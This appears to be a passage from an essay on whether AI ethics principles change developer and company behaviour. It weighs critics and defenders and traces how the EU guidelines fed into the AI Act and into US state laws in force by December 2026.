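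He does not claim that medicine's norms have prevented all negligence, but they do give people a standard for recognising it. The ACM experiment provides slight evidence that remembering a past disaster can help software developers in a similar way. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after finishing the questionnaire had chosen to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the 44 who did not mention it, a statistically significant difference. McNamara and colleagues suggest linking developers' decisions to well-known cases of this kind. However, the researchers did not assign students to hear about the scandal, so those who knew of it may already have been more interested in ethics.

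### Munn's "isolated principles"

Munn blames the culture developers work in, writing that "unethical AI is the logical byproduct of an unethical industry." He thinks a code that covers only the product comes too late, because the company's habits have already shaped what its engineers notice.

Munn's examples from industry are a memo about sex that the head of a ride-sharing company wrote for a staff celebration, a survey of more than 200 women in Silicon Valley in which 60% reported unwanted sexual advances, a lawsuit over racist treatment at a factory, and an employee's memo against diversity programmes. These all concern how people behave at work. Munn assumes that such behaviour leads teams to make worse decisions about AI systems, but his argument needs evidence of this and none of the examples provides it. The link is plausible, since a company that ignores complaints about harassment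 may also ignore complaints about its software, and a team that drives out women and minorities loses people who might have spotted a problem.

His evidence on teaching is more relevant. He cites research that found little computer ethics in Spanish computer science degrees, and a survey that found 12 Australian university curricula covered professionalism but neglected wider questions about society and the planet. Some courses leave ethics to the last few sessions, if time allows. These gaps explain why a new developer might not recognise an ethical problem, but they do not show that more teaching would change what she does at work.

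Munn concludes that AI development happens in an "a-ethical" space, where ethical dilemmas never come up, but his own sources contradict this. The developers in Vakkuri's interviews all considered ethics important, and Hagendorff describes protests by Google employees against a military project called Maven and by Microsoft employees against the company's work for US immigration enforcement. Google withdrew from Maven. Many developers evidently see ethical problems but lack a way to turn that concern into decisions.

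### Better people or better employers

Hagendorff's main remedy for developers is virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with character more than rules. He argues that guidelines encourage people to tick boxes and are so general that it is easy to pass responsibility to someone else. He wants families, schools and companies to cultivate virtues such as honesty, courage and empathy, so that developers think about the consequences of their work and sometimes refuse to do it. He also asks for laws, audits, bodies that handle complaints and compensate people, and more ethics in university courses.

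Mittelstadt wants attention to shift from professional ethics to the ethics of organisations. He argues that focusing on unethical individuals conveniently distracts from unethical organisations and business models, and that the institutions that employ developers will always constrain them. He welcomes employee protests, but thinks it unacceptable for people's privacy or autonomy to depend on a developer's personal convictions, especially when acting on those convictions can damage her career.

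The two remedies can coexist, and Hagendorff also complains that companies do not empower engineers to raise concerns. They conflict over what should happen when an employer overrules a conscientious developer. Suppose a developer at the bank finds that the software exceeds its limit on wrongful refusals, and her manager tells her to release it anyway. In Hagendorff's view, she needs the courage to refuse. Mittelstadt would consider a system that depends on her courage defective, because the bank should have a procedure that stops the release whether or not she refuses.

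The Volkswagen case supports Mittelstadt. Engineers there raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities, and the company sold the cars. More courage might have led someone to alert the authorities, but a whistleblower would not have been necessary if the company had been required to act on the first objection. By contrast, Google employees who acted together over Maven changed what the company did, although Hagendorff suspects that Google's fear for its reputation also played a part.

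*Good apples in good barrels* suggests that conscientious people respond more strongly when an organisation enforces its code, so virtuous developers could make an organisational remedy more effective. This partly supports Hagendorff's interest in character, but it does not show that a school or company can make people more conscientious, which his proposal depends on.

### Principles as a way to change the culture

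If culture determines whether developers follow a rule, principles might be useful for changing that culture. Seger argues this in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance*. She accepts that principles are hard to translate into rules, but sees their main value in their "cultural influence". Principles give a profession a shared vocabulary, which affects the problems its members notice and the solutions they consider. Over time, members come to expect certain conduct of each other, and then of themselves.

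Seger argues that rules work better when people believe in the principles behind them, because they then follow the rules willingly and apply their spirit to cases the rules do not cover. In her example of informed consent, a doctor who believes in patients' autonomy makes sure that they understand the treatment, while one who thinks the doctor knows best does only the minimum the rule requires. Seger therefore wants both principles and external regulation, though she does not expect people to change just because a list of principles is posted.

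Her argument fits Mittelstadt's history of medicine surprisingly well. He holds that principles need shared norms to work, but he also describes how principlism arose partly to correct an inadequate professional morality and went on to shape training and conduct. Principles can evidently help create the norms they depend on. This is harder in AI because the process in medicine relied on a profession whose members cared about each other's good opinion, and on the institutions that trained and disciplined them, whereas a developer who ignores fairness may not lose anyone's respect.

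Seger offers an analogy and a plausible mechanism, but no data on AI developers. A survey of other employees gives her modest support. The 465 respondents whose companies had a code rated their managers and colleagues as more ethical than did the 301 whose companies had none, even when they could not recall what the code contained. One would expect this if codes worked through culture, but the survey measured perceptions, and companies with a healthier culture may be more likely to adopt a code. The ACM experiment does not count against Seger, because it tested the effect of a single reading and she describes a change over years. A better test would follow development teams before and after their employers adopted a set of principles, and compare them with similar teams elsewhere.

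Other defenders answer Munn that guidelines can directly demand a better culture. The set with more than 70 requirements calls for a common culture that strongly promotes ethical behaviour, has a low tolerance for unethical behaviour and welcomes internal audits. It also calls for people of different sexes, ages and ethnicities to take part in reviewing a system. This disproves the idea that guidelines must be confined to the product, but it is much weaker evidence of uptake because it doesn't show whether any company has complied. The companies that most need the requirement are also the least likely to adopt it, and the defenders concede that it is no "silver bullet".

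Some AI organisations follow practices much like those the guidelines recommend. Their reasons are mostly pragmatic, such as complying with regulation, keeping customers' trust and managing risk.

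## Sanctions, commercial incentives and the law

A bank that treats applicants fairly to keep their trust may stop when fairness becomes expensive or the public loses interest. Mittelstadt points out that fear for its reputation restrains a company only while people are paying attention. He compares developers with doctors to show what else could hold a developer to a principle.

### What a doctor risks and a developer does not

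A doctor owes her patients a fiduciary duty, so she must act in their best interests. If she is negligent, a patient can sue her, and a medical board can end her career by taking away her licence. These outside penalties also strengthen the profession's own rules, because doctors know they can be penalised for breaking them.

In most countries, a developer at the bank needs no licence to work. The ACM or the IEEE can expel her for breaking its code of ethics, but she can keep working as a developer. She owes no fiduciary duty to loan applicants. According to Mittelstadt, companies and their employees owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders, and no comparable duty puts the public's interests first.

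He considers the objection that medicine faces commercial pressure too, since hospitals have to stay solvent and private companies develop many new treatments. He answers that strict regulation prevents these hospitals and companies from sacrificing patients to profit. AI companies face comparable rules only in some areas, such as data protection.

Signing a code that has no clear, enforceable obligations costs a company nothing and can improve its reputation at once. Following the code is expensive, because the company would have to consult the people affected, perhaps employ an ethicist, and settle disagreements about what fairness requires. The cheapest course is therefore to sign and do nothing more. This explains why a company might adopt principles it does not follow, but it does not show how many companies do this.

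### Profit and protest

Hagendorff attributes the weakness of AI ethics to market incentives. Companies want to sell AI products quickly, and skipping an ethical question is often the easiest way to stay on schedule. He quotes the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who wrote that ethics "plays the role of a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane". Talk of an AI race between the United States, China and Europe adds to the pressure, because ethical checks start to look like obstacles that help rivals.

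Hagendorff also draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory that business, science and other social systems each follow their own logic. If business decisions are based on profit, ethical arguments can have only a limited influence on them. Hagendorff warns against applying this to every case. Google, for example, withdrew from Project Maven after staff protests, though he suspects it was partly protecting its reputation.

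That makes his explanation hard to test, since he can cite profit as the reason whether a company ignores its principles or gives in to protesters. Maven does suggest that companies respond to ethical objections when ignoring them would hurt the business. A legal penalty hurts the business even when no employees protest and no journalists are interested.

### Promises that companies withdrew

In 2019 Google announced an outside council of philosophers, engineers and policy experts to review its projects against its AI principles. Munn cites the council as an example of "toothless principles" because it had no power to veto or halt a project. Google dissolved it little more than a week after announcing it, when employees objected to one of its members. Since Google kept the final decision for itself, the episode reveals little about what a council with real powers could achieve.

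Google's own principles provide a better test. The 2018 list included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, which Google removed in February 2025. The weapons ban was much more specific than a commitment to fairness, so vagueness is not a good explanation for its removal. Google had made the rule and was free to delete it. The pledge may still have influenced the company's decisions for more than six years, and because it was public, outsiders could see when Google removed it.

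In February 2026 Anthropic, a developer of large AI models, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. These were safety commitments, which described what the company would do if its safeguards fell behind its models, whereas an ethics principle only names a value. The case still supports the argument about enforcement, because even a promise of specific conduct is easy to drop when only the company that made it can enforce it. A company that pauses alone also risks falling behind its competitors, and a law that applied to all of them would reduce that risk.

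### Whether voluntary principles delay law

Some critics argue that voluntary principles hold back the laws that could enforce them. Hagendorff thinks companies use guidelines to suggest to legislators that the industry can govern itself. His example is the Partnership on AI, an association whose members at the time included Amazon, Google and Baidu. A company can point to its membership when somebody questions whether it takes regulation seriously. Mittelstadt also finds it hard to dismiss the suspicion that industry sponsors principles to delay regulation. Critics call this ethics washing, which means using ethical statements to look responsible or fend off regulation without changing conduct.

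Nemitz (2018), a European Commission official, made an early version of the argument in *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence*. He recalled the experience of the "lawless Internet" when discussing how to shape AI. According to Munn, he regarded the focus on ethics as a genius move by corporations and wanted legislation to follow quickly, because laws have democratic legitimacy and governments can enforce them.

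Rességuier and Rodrigues (2020), in *AI ethics should not remain toothless!*, warn that using ethics as a substitute for law invites abuse. This warning would not apply to a principle that supplements a law. They also argue that ethics "has powerful teeth" that people working on AI barely use, although Munn cites them for the claim that AI ethics has no teeth.

To prove that principles delay law, critics would need to identify a bill that legislators postponed or weakened because companies had published principles. Lobbying records or a comparison of countries where companies made more and fewer promises could provide such evidence, but neither Hagendorff nor Munn offers any. Munn quotes the researcher Ochigame, who thinks that ethical AI served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legal restrictions and that the Partnership on AI's recommendations consistently suited its corporate members. This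 is evidence about motives and does not show that the effort succeeded. Munn's other examples, Uber and Airbnb, outpaced regulators by expanding quickly, and he does not suggest that ethical principles helped them.

Some evidence counts against the charge that AI principles delay legislation. Ten of the 22 guidelines in Hagendorff's sample discuss a legislative framework for AI or its legal status. *From Principles to Process* (Yilma, 2025) finds that governments' principles often serve as building blocks for legislation, and that companies and civil society groups now commonly call for laws too. Hagendorff argues that such calls can be vague and superficial, and gives Google's as an example. The charge is plausible for some companies, but nobody has shown that it holds for AI principles in general.

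### Whether principles drain resources

Munn also claims that principles take money and expertise from better work, which could be true even if principles never delayed a law. One of his alternatives is "AI justice", which considers not only the software but also how power is distributed in the society that uses it. Developers would work with groups they rarely consult, such as children, migrants and people of colour. He also wants narrower work on accuracy and auditing. For example, if a program misclassifies dark-skinned faces because its training images show mostly light-skinned people, developers can build a more balanced dataset. They can also publish a "model card", a short document that reports how well a model performs for different groups. Munn wants lawsuits, fines and bans to back up this work.

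Munn gives no evidence that the companies, universities and funders that paid for principles would otherwise have paid for these alternatives. According to Hagendorff, Google and Microsoft published lists of principles and also released tools for reducing bias, so publishing principles did not stop them from building tools. They might still have built more or better tools without the principles.

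Defenders of guidelines add that many of the documents Munn criticises already contain his alternatives. Many guidelines call for audits and transparency, and some for consulting underrepresented groups. The Montreal Declaration says that AI must help eliminate domination based on differences of power, wealth or knowledge. This overlap weakens the contrast between principles and Munn's alternatives, though a guideline's demand is not evidence that a company has met it.

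Munn sounded less certain in an interview soon after his paper appeared, transcribed in *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics* (Hendrix, 2022). When asked whether a professional code such as the ACM's is fruitless, he answered that it is "good as a starting point", provided that members agree on what its terms mean. He suggested that, for engineers, transparency could mean showing users how a system reaches its decisions. His paper also gives professional societies a role in improving AI through codes of conduct. Both suggestions would require people to spend time on the kind of document he calls a distraction.

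### Enforcement from outside the guideline

Defenders of guidelines accept that a guideline has no force on its own, but they deny that this is a fault in the guideline. A law can enforce it, or a company can make a binding public statement that it follows the guideline and become liable if it does not.

Defenders also compare guidelines with the CE marking on many products sold in Europe. By putting the mark on a toy, for example, a manufacturer certifies that the toy meets EU standards on matters such as health and safety. Manufacturers can often do this without an outside inspector. Defenders take this as evidence that enforcement can rely partly on companies acting in good faith.

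The comparison is weaker than it looks because EU law requires the CE marking on certain products, and public authorities can order unsafe or falsely marked ones off the market. The marking therefore shows that self-certification can work when a law supports it, which is close to Mittelstadt's own view. The defenders are still right that an unenforced guideline can be useful, because legislators can later turn its requirements into law.

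### How guidelines became part of the EU's AI Act

More than 350 organisations tried out the European Union's 2019 AI ethics guidelines. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it based the requirements for high-risk systems on these guidelines. The requirements cover data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security.

The final Act acknowledges the connection in its recitals, the non-binding introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. Under the European Commission's *Recital 7*, the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. *Recital 27* describes the guidelines' seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles". Developers should apply them "when possible", and they should serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. Such codes need clear objectives and ways of measuring performance,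 according to a Portuguese government page, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*. The guidelines as a whole remain voluntary, although parts of them have become binding.

In *AIA in-depth #3b*, the Dutch organisation ALLAI compared the Commission's draft with the guidelines and found that the draft left out requirements on human autonomy, privacy, explainability, non-discrimination, and environmental and societal well-being. Some of these gaps matter less than others. Data protection law already covers much of privacy, and O'Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, argues that it outweighs ethical considerations there. Calling a company's use of personal data unethical adds little if the use is already illegal, and gives nobody a strong ground to act if it is legal. The final Act also filled part of the gap on explainability by giving people a right to an explanation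 of some decisions that affect them.

ALLAI also wanted an outside assessment of every high-risk system and a fiduciary duty to act in the interest of the people affected. The final Act contains no such duty and lets most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

This history should make critics more cautious about accusations of ethics washing. Munn reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European group, called the guidelines "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague". His article was titled "Ethics washing made in Europe". Two years later the Commission used the guidelines as a basis for a binding law. Metzinger may have been right about the wording, but its vagueness did not prevent legislation. It is harder to say whether the guidelines made the law come sooner, since nobody knows when the Commission would have acted without them.

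Principles do not always lead to law. Yilma describes the EU guidelines as a "temporary way station" to the AI Act, but he found few AI laws outside Europe. The United Kingdom had issued non-binding guidance, and African countries had mostly adopted national strategies. He also found it unclear how far principles written by civil society groups had influenced legislation. He draws a warning from "Internet bills of rights", declarations of digital rights that multiplied after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about surveillance. Interest in most of them faded within a few years, although Brazil passed a law in 2014 that recognises some of the same rights.

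### What was binding by December 2026

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, gives misleading information, or refuses access to a model. When it sets the amount, it must consider any voluntary commitments the company made under relevant codes of practice.

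The bank's loan-scoring software falls under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, amended the Act and postponed those rules. They will apply to systems such as the bank's from December 2027, more than eight years after the guidelines appeared.

Some American states have also passed laws for developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 is in force, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. By contrast, the September 2026 accord between the White House and AI companies is voluntary, so it does not give the public the legal protection that Mittelstadt thinks is missing.

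The table compares what critics and campaigners have asked for with these laws.

| Remedy | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fines | In force in the EU for providers of general-purpose models |
| Independent audits | Due in Illinois from 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | In force in California for staff of the largest developers |
| Compensation for people harmed | Not provided by the EU's fines, which punish the company |
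| Fiduciary duty to the people affected | Not in any of these laws |
| Licences for developers of high-risk AI | Not in any of these laws |

Mittelstadt's proposal to license developers remains the least tried. He finds it odd that societies license professionals who serve the public but not the people who build systems to assist or replace them. To keep licensing manageable, he would start with developers of systems that are riskier or built for the public sector, such as facial recognition for the police. He admits that earlier proposals to license computing professionals had little success. Licensing could also protect established companies, since new competitors may find it harder to bear the cost. O'Hara suspects that tech developers may welcome ethical codes for the same reason.

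The new laws cover only some of the topics in the principles. The state laws mainly address severe risks from the most powerful models, so they cover safety and some aspects of transparency but contain little on fairness, privacy or the environment. California does, however, protect whistleblowers, a topic that most of the guidelines in Hagendorff's sample do not discuss.

None of the three state laws is aimed at a bank's loan-scoring software, though ordinary laws against discrimination in lending still apply. In the EU, the bank will face specific duties from December 2027. But it will generally check its own compliance, and it will still have to decide which error rates to equalise.
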